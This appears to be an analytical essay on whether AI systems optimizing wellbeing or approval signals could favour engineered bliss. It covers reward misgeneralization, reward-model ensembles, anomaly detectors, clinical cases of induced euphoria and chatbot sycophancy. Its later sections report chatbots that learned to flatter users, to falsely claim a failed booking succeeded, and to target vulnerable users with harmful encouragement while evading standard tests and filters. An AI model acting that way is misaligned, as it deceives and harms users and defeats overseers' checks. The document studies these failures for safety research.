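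Armstrong wants the AI to notice that the face and the word no longer match, and to generate a separate candidate reward for each. It can then ask a human which reward to pursue, or choose actions that do reasonably well under both.

Deciding which candidates to generate is hard. Armstrong gives the example of images with one handwritten digit above another. In the training images, the digits are either both zeros or both ones. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a computer could classify the images using any of hundreds of curves and strokes. Unlabelled images can show which features vary independently. If they include a zero above a one, the computer can learn to treat the top and bottom digits as separate features. If they include digits whose left and right halves don't match, it should divide the features differently.

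For bliss, the important candidates are "people feel good" and "people's lives go well". An AI could tell them apart if it had data on people who felt good while their lives went badly, and if the data described their lives as well as their feelings. It would never arrive at the second candidate from mood records alone, however many it had.

Armstrong is fairly optimistic about a related case, in which an AI learns from videos of happy people. The reward that fits best may be one for producing more such videos. He believes the next most plausible candidate would be a reward for real people being happy, because a system that understands the world would find that idea simple, though he says he hasn't proved this. Even if he is right, this would not protect against engineered bliss, because the people in it are real and happy. The AI would have to reject that candidate too and find a reward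 based on how people's lives are going.

### The coin at the end of the level

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested the approach in *CoinRun*, a video game. The player starts at the left of a level and has to collect a coin while avoiding lava and monsters. In all 100,000 training levels, the coin was at the far right, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward. The researchers then moved the coin to random places and tested agents on 50,000 new levels.

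A standard agent collected the coin in 59.1% of levels, while an agent that kept moving right, sometimes jumping, collected it in 55.5%. The standard agent's advantage probably came only from avoiding hazards better, not from having partly learned the intended goal. The researchers watched it run past a coin and jump against the right-hand wall indefinitely.

Their own agent explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward, saving images from the first 50 steps of each. From these images their algorithm produced two candidate rewards, one for going right and one for getting the coin. One version of the agent maximized the average of the two. For another version, a human looked at a high-scoring image for each candidate and picked the intended reward, and the agent then trained on it.

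| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Maximizes the average of both candidates | 65.4% |
| Pursues the candidate a human picked | 71.7% |

A single answer from a human therefore helped a good deal, and the agent benefited even without it. But the evidence comes from one game and an algorithm owned by the company where Armstrong and a co-author worked.

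The coin was also visible, so once it appeared in the middle of a level, the images contained everything the algorithm needed to separate the two goals. If the researchers had cropped the coin out of every image, the algorithm could not have formed the right candidate, and the human could not have picked it out. A person who compares the mood records of a happy user and a user in engineered bliss has the same problem. Neither record shows what the person would object to, so the AI can ask the question and still get a useless answer.

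Averaging two candidates is also a weaker safeguard than planning for the worst case. Suppose one candidate scores how people feel and the other scores how their lives go. An ordinary good life scores 7 on both, while bliss scores 10 on the first and 5 on the second. The averages are 7 and 7.5, so an agent that maximizes the average chooses bliss. An agent that compares the worst scores, 7 and 5, chooses the ordinary life. An AI that averages can therefore choose bliss even if it has formed the right candidate, provided the score for feeling is high enough to outweigh the other.

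### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is another way to keep several interpretations of the training data. If its members disagree about a case, the AI can become cautious. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran a large test of this idea at Google. They pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then trained five reward models from each, giving 25 for every task and model size.

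The 25 models were almost equally accurate on examples like those in training, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points, but they differed much more on unfamiliar text. When choosing the best of 16 replies or summaries, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time. Disagreement can therefore help identify unfamiliar cases, at least when the ensemble's members come from different pretraining runs.

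Ensembles also improved results. The researchers used reward models to choose among candidate summaries of Reddit posts, then measured how often a larger reward model rated the chosen summary above an ordinary one. It did so 85.3% of the time for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and 90% for an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately.

But the improvement was limited, because chatbots trained against an ensemble still developed habits that its members jointly rewarded. About 8% of the replies in the human preference data were lists, and annotators rejected list-style replies about as often as they preferred them. After training, roughly half of the replies were lists, both for chatbots trained against the ensemble and for those trained against three of its five members individually. Summaries doubled in length, because annotators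 had slightly preferred longer ones. In a task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from that boundary, where all the models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

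Their explanation fits bliss only partly. Under the argument about bliss, the record lies close to familiar examples, where reward models can be expected to agree. If annotators nearly always preferred cheerful people, every member of an ensemble would learn to score cheerfulness highly, without any strange extrapolation. The members would probably agree more strongly about bliss than they did about lists.

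The list example also suggests a possible defence, which is to monitor the whole population. A single list is unremarkable, since about one in twelve of the original replies was a list, but a chatbot that writes lists half the time is obviously odd. Similarly, one very happy person is ordinary, but a town where everyone reports 9.5 out of 10 is not. An alarm that examined the whole population would detect mass bliss even if it could not detect any individual case. But it would miss an AI that gave implants to a few people, and it would also go off if the AI had made the whole town happy by curing a disease.

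### Why agreement can't reveal a shared error

Later work explains mathematically why more reward models, or a more sensitive measure of their disagreement, may not help. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, a preprint, write the score that model j gives to a reply as

rⱼ = q + bⱼ + eⱼ

where q is the reply's true quality, bⱼ is the model's general tendency to score replies to that prompt high or low, and eⱼ is its error on this particular reply. In a simple case, the error has two independent parts, eⱼ = c + uⱼ. The part c is shared by all the models, and uⱼ belongs to one model. With J models, and leaving aside the general tendencies,

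Variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(u)

The shared part c is missing from the second formula. Averaging can't remove it, and disagreement can't detect it.

In a hypothetical example, two ensembles have four models each. In the first, the shared error has a variance of 4 and the individual errors have a variance of 1, so the average error has a variance of 4.25 and the expected disagreement is 0.75. In the second, the models share no error and the individual errors have a variance of 4, so the average error has a variance of 1 and the expected disagreement is 3. An AI that becomes cautious when disagreement is high would be less cautious with the first ensemble, even though its average error has a higher variance. Expanding the first ensemble to 100 models would reduce that variance only to 4.01.

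Afrin and Shihab also prove a more general result that doesn't depend on splitting the error into independent parts. They take any quantity h that varies from reply to reply and averages zero, add it to the true quality, and subtract it from every model's error. The two changes cancel, so every score and every measure of disagreement stays the same. The scores therefore fit the original and altered qualities equally well, and only outside information or further assumptions can show which set is right.

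The result is especially awkward for bliss. Suppose three reward models score an ordinary good life and a life of engineered bliss.

| | Ordinary good life | Engineered bliss |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from the three models | 6, 7, 8 | 8, 9, 10 |
| Average score | 7 | 9 |
| Disagreement (variance) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| True wellbeing, according to a hedonist | 7 | 9 |
| True wellbeing, according to a critic | 9 | 7 |

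The hedonist thinks the average is right, while the critic thinks all three models score the ordinary life 2 too low and bliss 2 too high. Both accounts fit the six scores, so the ensemble gives an AI no reason to favour one over the other. The models' scores differ by the same modest amount for both lives, so an alarm based on disagreement would treat the two lives alike.

This doesn't prove that reward models do share an error about bliss. It proves that their agreement would be no evidence against one.

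Searching more options for a high score makes shared errors more dangerous. Afrin and Shihab show that, under certain assumptions, an AI that picks the option with the highest average score from K options will overvalue it in expectation by at most √(2v · log K), apart from any constant tendency to score high. Here v describes the spread of the average error, including the shared part. Going from 32 options to 1,024 raises this limit by about 41%. In a search through millions of interventions, a shared error has many chances to determine which one is chosen.

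### Shared errors in real reward models

The researchers tested how much real reward models share the same errors. They combined four models from three families and used them to choose among up to 32 chatbot replies. The models' errors varied about as much as one would expect from one and a half independent models. Using four models instead of one still reduced the overvaluation of the chosen replies by about a third for one chatbot and nearly half for the other. Each comparison used only one set of models, so the reduction could partly depend on which models were in it.

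A second test avoided that problem by trying all 31 combinations of five reward models on school-level maths questions, where a program can check the answers. Averaging all five picked a correct answer for 10% of the 120 test questions. About 37% of the questions had at least one correct answer among the 32 available, so the ensemble usually missed a correct answer when there was one. It was still right 2.8 percentage points more often than a typical single model (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8).

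Combining the scores more cautiously, by taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, made little difference. These methods picked a correct answer 10.8% of the time, which the researchers could not distinguish from 10%. The chatbot solved only 3% of the questions in a single attempt, so these results may not carry over to better systems.

Somebody could also look up the right answers to the maths test, which wouldn't be possible for a wellbeing test. Afrin and Shihab call an outside measure of quality an anchor, and they show that noise in an anchor looks exactly like an error shared by every reward model. Two anchors solve this problem if their errors are independent of each other and of the models' errors. In practice, the two separate reward models the researchers used as anchors had a correlation of 0.42 on maths questions and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where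 they tended to rank replies in opposite orders.

Finding two suitable anchors for wellbeing would be difficult. A satisfaction survey and a family report come from different people, but a wonderful mood would raise both. If the objection to bliss is that wellbeing is more than mood, both anchors would contain the error they are supposed to reveal. Asking people beforehand whether they would want the implant would be more informative, because their answer doesn't depend on how they feel once they have it.

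### Detectors that look for unfamiliar inputs

An AI could also use a detector that examines the input rather than the ensemble. Experiments with such detectors have been discouraging for photographs and more hopeful for chatbots.

Li and colleagues, whose classifier could barely tell dogs from familiar classes, argue that most detectors are designed to answer the wrong question. Some measure whether an input's features are far from those in training, and others measure whether the model is unsure which familiar label to choose, but neither measurement is equivalent to testing whether the input came from a new source.

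The researchers tested 14 image models using uncertainty-based detectors, each set to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images. The networks were as confident about pictures of striped textures as about the objects they had learned to recognize. The researchers also tested a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its detectors accepted more than 90% of the examples from two other datasets.

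Uncertainty also produced false alarms. The networks were uncertain about photographs that showed several familiar objects, because more than one label was correct. A wellbeing model might similarly be uncertain about someone with a painful but meaningful life, even though such lives are common, and confident about someone whose every measurement is excellent. An AI that asked for help whenever its model was uncertain would then ask about the first person when it should ask about the second.

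Li and colleagues tested a popular approach to detecting unfamiliar inputs, which is to estimate the uncertainty in a classifier's parameters. Ensembles are meant to measure the same uncertainty. As the researchers added more training images of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, the uncertainty shrank and the classifier became worse at detecting images of anything else. Similarly, a developer who collected millions more records of ordinary happy people could expect the members of an ensemble to agree more closely about happy records in general, including those of people in bliss.

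Some detectors identify unfamiliar inputs by estimating how common each input is. Li and colleagues explain why this can fail even when the estimate is perfect. Suppose familiar readings have an average of 0 and unfamiliar ones an average of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A reading of 1.5 is well within the familiar range, but it is about 2.7 times as common among unfamiliar readings. A reading of −3 is very rare among familiar readings, but even rarer among unfamiliar ones. A detector therefore needs information about how unfamiliar readings are distributed to judge where a reading came from.

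An AI considering an implant knows the alternative, because it is planning to bring it about. It could compare how often such a perfect record arises in ordinary life with how often the implant would produce one. But the detector would then be using information about the cause of the happiness, so it would no longer be purely state-keyed.

These experiments suggest that good performance on familiar cases doesn't guarantee that a model has kept the information needed to recognize unfamiliar ones. They mostly tested detectors on photographs of new kinds of object, such as dogs, so they don't establish that a detector would fail to flag engineered bliss states.

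### Over-optimized replies that do stand out

The strongest experimental evidence against the argument about bliss comes from chatbots. *InfoRM* (2024) introduced the InfoRM system, which filters a reward model's features. When the researchers trained chatbots hard against a reward model, some replies earned high scores by exploiting its flaws, and these replies consistently appeared as outliers in the filtered features. Miao and colleagues then found the same pattern in the wider tests described earlier.

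They also turned the distance into a safeguard. During training, the chatbot maximizes

reward − γ · D

where D is the Mahalanobis distance from the replies it gave before reinforcement learning, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. In one comparison on requests for help, GPT-4 preferred the resulting chatbot to one trained with an ordinary reward model 59.8% of the time, and preferred the ordinary one 10.9% of the time. The rest were ties. Against a chatbot trained with the average of an ensemble, the figures were 50.9% and 13.6%. Penalizing unfamiliar features, together with the filtering, therefore worked better than averaging several models.

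This could plausibly extend to bliss. An AI that searches hard for a high score tends to push things to extremes, so one that maximized happiness might produce happiness more extreme than anything in its training data. As in the earlier example with ten-point scales, a detector would flag this only if the measurements could record such extremes.

How the researchers found the exploitative replies limits what the result can show. GPT-4 identified them by looking for known faults, so it would probably have counted replies as normal if they exploited the reward model while looking excellent. The experiment therefore shows only that recognizably bad replies are outliers, whereas bliss would look good to the judge as well.

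Miao and colleagues also propose monitoring the share of a chatbot's replies whose distance exceeds a limit, since a rising share indicates that the chatbot is exploiting the reward. With the invented weekly records from the previous section, however, exploitation would lower the share. About 5% of ordinary people exceed the limit of 7.8 on squared distance, but a person in bliss, at 3.7, does not. If the AI gave everybody the bliss record, the share would fall from about 5% to zero. A sudden fall ought to worry developers too, but those watching only for an increase would be reassured.

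The penalty has a similar difficulty. Suppose the reward is satisfaction plus cheerfulness minus complaints. An average week scores 11 and a week of bliss scores 19, at a distance of about 1.9. The AI would choose bliss unless γ exceeded about 4.2. With a penalty that strong, it would also not help someone have an equally good week by ordinary means, because that week would have the same record as the week of bliss.

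## Clinical cases of induced or unusually constant good mood

Doctors' reports on people whose mood was affected by an electrode, a rare genetic change or an illness contain real readings, which can replace the invented weekly records used earlier. The important questions in each case are what a model would have recorded if it had only satisfaction, mood and complaints, and which other facts would have shown that something was unusual.

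### A patient who asked to be a little happier

Deep brain stimulation sends electrical pulses through electrodes implanted in the brain. It effectively treats some movement disorders, such as Parkinson's disease, and doctors have also tried it for severe psychiatric illness.

One patient, a 33-year-old German man with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and severe anxiety, had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a central part of the brain's reward system. They had already eased his symptoms. When he needed a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate how he felt from 1 to 10. Synofzik and two colleagues discussed the case in a 2012 article, "How Happy Is Too Happy?" The ratings below come from Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an excerpt from a book by the science writer Lone Frank.

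| Setting | Wellbeing | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts | Roughly normal | Roughly normal |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts the patient broke into a huge smile. A model given only his ratings, expression and lack of complaints would have classified this as an excellent moment in an ordinary life. At 5 volts he felt ecstatic and very anxious at once, an odd combination that a detector might flag.

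Suppose an AI controlled the dial and scored each setting as wellbeing minus anxiety. Four volts would score at least 9, and 5 volts would score at most 3. The AI would choose 4 volts, so seeking reward would lead it away from the setting most likely to set off an alarm.

Other evidence could have shown that the 4-volt state was induced. The man's wellbeing had risen from 2 to 10 in one session, although nothing in his life had changed. A model with a single reading could not detect that jump. He also told Synofzik that the state was like being high on drugs. A model that read the conversation might treat this remark as a warning, but the two ratings do not record it.

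They agreed on 3 volts. The next day the man felt fine, but he asked for a higher setting because he wanted to be a "little happier" in the weeks ahead. Synofzik refused, explaining that people should leave room for their mood to rise and fall so that they can experience good events as good. His objection was about how long the feeling lasts and whether it responds to events, neither of which the ratings measured.

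The request also shows a problem with counting complaints. Refusing it left Synofzik with a patient who wanted something more, whereas granting it might have left him with no complaint at all. The man soon stopped coming to check-ups and his doctors lost track of him, so a database would contain no further complaints from him either.

Synofzik and his colleagues objected that nobody had shown that raising someone's happiness this way would benefit the patient, especially given the cost. They did not think it was necessarily unethical. The man spent only part of a test session at 4 volts, so his case can't show whether he would have benefited, or how he would have worked or treated his family after a year at that voltage.

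A Dutch psychiatrist faced a similar request from a young woman with OCD. At one setting of her device she suddenly felt very happy, but her compulsions were as bad as before. She asked him to leave it at that setting, but he turned it off because he saw his job as relieving her symptoms, not making her happy. A symptom questionnaire would have helped a detector in this case, because severe compulsions and great happiness are an unusual combination.

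### Other changes of mood during stimulation

In 2003 the neurologist Helen Mayberg and the surgeon Andres Lozano operated on a woman with severe depression and stimulated area 25, a small brain region that becomes active when people think of something sad. According to Nautilus, the woman felt a sudden great calm, which she compared to seeing the first shoots of spring. The feeling vanished when the current stopped. Mayberg's patients often had lasting improvement, but it came gradually over the following months and without euphoria. A wellbeing model would have correctly recorded these patients as recovering from depression.

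*What's in a "smile?"* (2004) describes a more conspicuous effect in a patient who received stimulation near the nucleus accumbens. The patient became euphoric and smiled on only one side of the face, and both effects ended when the stimulation did. A person watching would probably have found the half smile strange, but software that only counted smiles would have recorded a happy patient.

The effects can also amount to illness. Haq, Foote and colleagues treated a young woman's OCD by stimulating the same general region, and she later had a manic episode. But the psychiatrist Thomas Schläpfer told Frank that he had never seen hypomania, a milder form of mania, in the patients he stimulated in another part of the reward system. When he set the current too high, he said, the worst they felt was a tingling, as if they had drunk too much coffee. Abnormal behaviour therefore seems to depend on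 the electrode's position and settings, and may not result from every improvement in mood.

### A case of compulsive stimulation

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation*, a 1986 report by Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, describes a more alarming case. Doctors had implanted an electrode deep in the brain of a 48-year-old woman with chronic pain, in the right thalamus. She could adjust the current herself, and she discovered that it also produced erotic sensations.

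Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the report's description of what followed. At the worst stage, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a chronic ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. She continued despite several episodes of abnormally rapid heartbeat. At times she begged someone to limit her access, then soon demanded the device back. During the last two years she also had frequent anxiety attacks, felt detached from herself, drank water compulsively and did almost nothing else.

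The description includes no satisfaction or mood scores. If asked how she felt during stimulation, she might have given a very positive answer. But her anxiety and pleas for help would eventually have counted as complaints, so even a crude model could have detected that something was wrong. Information about her hygiene or family life would have made the problem easier to detect. However, an alarm based on such signs would go off only after the harm had begun.

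Medical measurements might not have made the problem obvious. Without stimulation, the right side of the woman's brain used unusually little glucose. Stimulation reversed this and removed the difference between the two sides. Her EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity, stayed the same. A model that compared her scans with those of healthy people might therefore have rated her brain as more normal during stimulation. Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation.

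An AI that inferred wellbeing from people's choices could make an even worse mistake, because this woman chose stimulation over almost everything else. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, a report on two patients, found that people will stimulate parts of their brains at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. Constant use is therefore poor evidence that someone feels good, especially when they keep asking others to take the device away.

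### A cheerful woman who felt almost no pain

A woman in Scotland was 66 before doctors recognized that her body worked unusually. She had come to hospital for a hand operation that normally causes considerable pain. Afterwards she rated her pain at 0 out of 10 and took no painkiller except paracetamol.

Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019), in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide*, traced this to two genetic changes. The enzyme FAAH normally breaks down anandamide, a substance the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. The woman had a common variant that makes FAAH less active, and she was missing a piece of a nearby gene that the researchers named FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained about 70% more anandamide than that of four people used for comparison. Her son was missing the same piece but did not have the variant, and he was only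 partly insensitive to pain.

She scored 0 out of 21 on a standard anxiety questionnaire and 0 on one for depression. Habib and colleagues describe her as talkative, happy and optimistic. She was fit and active, lived with her husband and had two children from an earlier marriage. Both questionnaires cover only the previous two weeks, so someone without her lifelong condition could get the same scores after a good fortnight.

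These scores show an absence of distress. They don't establish bliss, because neither questionnaire measures how intense good feelings are, and many contented people with ordinary genes could also score zero. Her case is useful because it combines a long-lasting biological cause with a largely ordinary life.

Her condition showed when her reactions didn't match what was happening to her. She had scars on her arms and hands from cuts and burns, and she often noticed a burn only when she smelled her flesh burning. She said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. She also had long-standing memory lapses, such as forgetting words mid-sentence, but many people without her condition have those too.

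She needed a hip replacement at 65 because the joint had badly degenerated, yet she said it didn't hurt. A model that treated few complaints as a sign of wellbeing would have scored her highly while the joint wore away. A model that also had her medical records could have detected decades earlier that she kept getting injured without complaining. Comparing complaints with medical records is a practical version of checking whether mood responds to events.

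Her doctors became curious when she felt no pain from pinching or from the movement of a tube in her vein, and referred her to specialists in the genetics of pain. Habib and colleagues hoped her case would lead to new treatments for pain and anxiety, and did not describe her cheerfulness as something to correct. Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023) investigated the biological mechanism further in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*.

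### How people rate their lives during mania

Mania is a period of abnormally high mood or energy that can severely disrupt a person's life. Hypomania is usually shorter and does not cause severe impairment. Both occur in bipolar disorder, which also involves periods of depression.

Some people in a manic episode rate their lives very highly. *Quality of life in bipolar disorder* (Michalak, Yatham and Lam, 2005) reviewed a study by Russo and colleagues that included 103 manic hospital patients and 138 patients with bipolar depression. Patients rated their satisfaction from 1 ("terrible") to 7 ("delighted"). The manic patients were generally the most satisfied of all the psychiatric patients, including those with other diagnoses.

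However, the manic patients' satisfaction correlated only weakly with measures of their functioning. A detector that had learned how satisfaction and functioning usually relate might flag a patient who was very satisfied but functioning poorly.

The questionnaires also missed many patients. Among those with mania, 31% did not complete the interview, compared with 12% of those with bipolar depression. Across all diagnoses, the most common reason was a lack of staff time, but some patients were too confused or agitated. If developers trained a wellbeing model only on completed interviews, the data could exclude some of the patients whose behaviour would have shown the illness most clearly.

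Other studies found much less happiness. Vojta and colleagues gave a short health questionnaire to 16 people with mania or hypomania and 30 people with bipolar disorder who were between episodes. The manic and hypomanic group had significantly worse mental health scores. In a study by Ritsner and colleagues, nine manic patients averaged 40% on a scale of enjoyment and satisfaction, higher than the depressed patients' 25% but far below the roughly 83% typical of the general US population. Michalak and colleagues point out that mania often includes symptoms of depression, which may explain some of the disagreement between studies.

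A questionnaire with several parts can reveal an unusual combination of scores even when one score looks good. In one drug trial, patients with manic or mixed episodes scored about 65 out of 100 for vitality but about 47 for social functioning. In another study, people between episodes scored 52 for vitality and 73 for social functioning. The comparison is rough because the two groups may have differed in other ways.

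In *Developing and Validating a Patient‐Centered Measure of Well‐Being in Bipolar Disorder*, Stromberg, Vinson and colleagues (2026) argue that common questionnaires wrongly treat an absence of symptoms as wellbeing. They worked with patients and families to develop a questionnaire that covers contentment, personal progress, a sense of control and having enough time, across areas such as work, relationships and health. Among the 192 people who completed it, the main wellbeing score did not correlate significantly with symptoms of mania.

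That result could mean that even a broad questionnaire fails to distinguish an elevated mood from a good life, though the test was weak because few participants had strong manic symptoms during the study. The questionnaire also relies on people's own accounts of their progress and control, which mania might inflate. Independent evidence, such as whether someone was still going to work, would avoid that problem.

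Designers can also give elevated and ordinary moods the same value by assumption. *Designing and testing of a health-economic Markov model to assess the cost-effectiveness* of treatments for bipolar disorder uses a quality-of-life scale on which 1 represents perfect health. Earlier research with patients gave values of 0.54 for mania, 0.80 for remission and 0.29 for depression. The modellers found no value for hypomania and gave it the same 0.80 as remission, because it causes no severe impairment. This may be reasonable for comparing treatments, but a system that used only those values could not tell a hypomanic period from an ordinary one.

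Manic episodes in the training data could also make induced euphoria look less unusual to a detector. Bipolar disorder affects nearly 4% of people, according to Stromberg and colleagues, so a large collection of records from ordinary life would probably include some of these episodes. The same records could still help the reward model if annotators had learned what happened after the episodes and rated them lower.

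### Which signs would have revealed each case

| Feature | Accumbens stimulation at 4 volts | Thalamic self-stimulation | FAAH-OUT | Mania |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction or mood | Wellbeing of 10 out of 10 | Erotic pleasure, but no score | Happy and optimistic, with a depression score of zero | Highest among patients in one large study, poor in others |
| Complaints | None | Anxiety and pleas to limit access | Very few, even after injuries | Vary between patients |
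| Duration | Part of one session | At least two years | Lifelong | Temporary episodes |
| Everyday behaviour | Unknown | Neglect, compulsion and inactivity | Largely ordinary | Often severely disrupted |
| Best clue | Sudden rise without any event to explain it | Neglect of self and family | Injuries without pain | Satisfaction that doesn't match functioning |
| Doctors' reaction | Refused a higher setting | Investigated and warned of addiction | Looked for a genetic cause | Treated the illness |

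The woman with the thalamic electrode and many people with mania behaved in visibly abnormal ways, so a check that used information about self-care, family life or work would have a good chance of flagging them. The woman with the FAAH-OUT deletion would pass that check, as well as one based only on satisfaction, mood and complaints.

Intense good moods, and not only mild ones, may be compatible with an ordinary life. If intense pleasure always led to neglect, monitoring people's behaviour would be an effective safeguard against engineered bliss. Mayberg does expect something like neglect from stimulation of the reward system, and predicts that patients would "demand more and more current".

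But these interventions were crude. The thalamic electrode was implanted to treat pain, and the erotic sensations were unintended. *Update on Neuromodulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression* notes that deep brain stimulation usually affects a relatively large volume of tissue and that its effects on the brain are far from understood. A more precise technology might produce intense pleasure without compulsion, and an AI that lost reward whenever people neglected themselves would have a reason to look for it.

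The published cases are too few and too selective to show how often an elevated mood goes unnoticed. Most of the stimulation reports here describe a single patient, and all of those patients were already ill. Some patients also appear in more than one report. *Deep Brain Stimulation in the Treatment of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* found 25 reports with a total of 130 patients, but only 90 of these were different people.

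Published cases probably over-represent conspicuous ones. A patient who injures her finger on her stimulator's controls is more likely to be written up than one who feels very happy, goes to work and never mentions it. Researchers learned of the woman with the FAAH-OUT deletion only because she needed surgery, and Habib and colleagues think other people like her remain undiagnosed.

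## AI systems optimized for approval or wellbeing scores

Companies and researchers have trained chatbots to win users' approval, and one group has searched for inputs that raise a language model's own wellbeing score. In the clinical cases, by contrast, nobody used an AI to search for a way to produce a good mood. The AI efforts give some idea of whether ordinary tests catch a system that has learned to score well for the wrong reasons.

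### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company started withdrawing it on 28 April.

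OpenAI trains its chatbots on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

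As a hypothetical example, suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 8 and a flattering one 6, while the thumbs signal scores them 5 and 9. With 80% of the weight on the primary signal, the honest reply gets a combined score of 7.4 and the flattering one 6.6. With 50%, the honest reply gets 6.5 and the flattering one 7.5. Training would start to favour flattery once the primary signal's weight fell below two-thirds, even if both signals scored every reply as before.

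OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the model |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus some high-stakes questions | Did not block the release |
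| Expert testers | Long hands-on conversations | Some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off |

None of OpenAI's required tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI considered holding back an update because of a few experts' impressions, although its test results were good. It released the update because the trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial was a weak check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. A chatbot trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well in a trial that counts them, whether or not its advice has improved. The reward and the trial could therefore share an error, as the members of an ensemble can.

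OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, which led to replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The company planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, which should help with flattery that people later regret.

### Whether the flattery was unfamiliar

A chatbot might tell someone that their plan is brilliant and that they should trust their instincts. Replies like this are common in ordinary conversation and appropriate when the plan is good, but the same words are dangerous when the person is about to spend their savings on something hopeless.

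A detector given only the reply would probably find nothing unusual. One given the plan as well would be more likely to flag the reply, because people rarely encourage a reckless plan so warmly. But it would have to detect that the plan was reckless, and the user's message might leave out the facts that made it reckless.

Most of the flattery therefore looks like familiar output produced for a new reason. After the update, praise depended less on whether an idea was good and more on whether the user would enjoy hearing it. A check on why a reply scored well could in principle detect that change.

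The replies were less ordinary as a group. A comparison of thousands of replies from the old and new versions would presumably have shown much more praise in the new ones, a shift like that in the chatbots that began writing half their replies as lists. The expert testers may have sensed this shift because they spent a long time with each new model. OpenAI doesn't mention running a detector for unfamiliar outputs, so the episode doesn't show that one would have failed.

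### Training chatbots on simulated users

The GPT-4o update combined several changes, so it is hard to tell how much the user ratings contributed. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied the effect of user ratings separately. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already received safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. They trained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then repeated the process with the new version.

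In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for people who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. These users rated encouragement highly, and within a few rounds of training the chatbot was encouraging them.

In another case, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. The chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. This is sensor tampering, because the user's approval depended on a false belief.

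A third setting is closer to engineered bliss. Simulated users asked whether they should try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. If they tried it, the simulation gave them a good experience, which could raise their ratings for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the harmful action. Their later ratings accurately reflected their enjoyment within the simulation, so the chatbot earned its reward partly by changing how users felt.

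The researchers acknowledge this setup is unrealistic. They decided in advance that the harmful action would feel good, and the chatbot could influence people only by talking to them. The experiment still shows that training an AI on honest reports of a good experience can teach it to bring about that experience at the person's expense.

The team then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward harmful encouragement. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to identify them from details about their character and past behaviour. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave everyone else appropriate advice. If, hypothetically, it gave harmful advice in 90% of its conversations with this group, only 1.8% of all its conversations would contain harmful advice.

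### How the standard tests performed

Williams and colleagues gave the trained chatbots two existing tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. The harmful chatbots often scored about the same as the original, and the one that targeted 2% of therapy users showed no difference at all. A general test is unlikely to include the personal details that trigger such selective behaviour, so the chatbot behaves well throughout.

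Extra safety training made the test results more misleading. The researchers mixed in standard safety examples, which in some runs made up as much as 75% of the training data. The therapy chatbot remained nearly as harmful, but its test scores improved, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have concluded that the training had worked.

Another approach used a second language model to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and started talking people out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed this subtler tactic, which also avoided bad ratings.

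Language models used as judges after training recognized overt harm, such as encouragement to take drugs, but could miss the subtler behaviour in the booking and advice settings. They also needed to see replies to the kinds of prompt used in training, which outside testers would not normally have.

When the researchers had the therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user's wellbeing. This reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply. A safety check that accepted it would have approved the advice, because the user's wellbeing is the reason designers want an AI to give.

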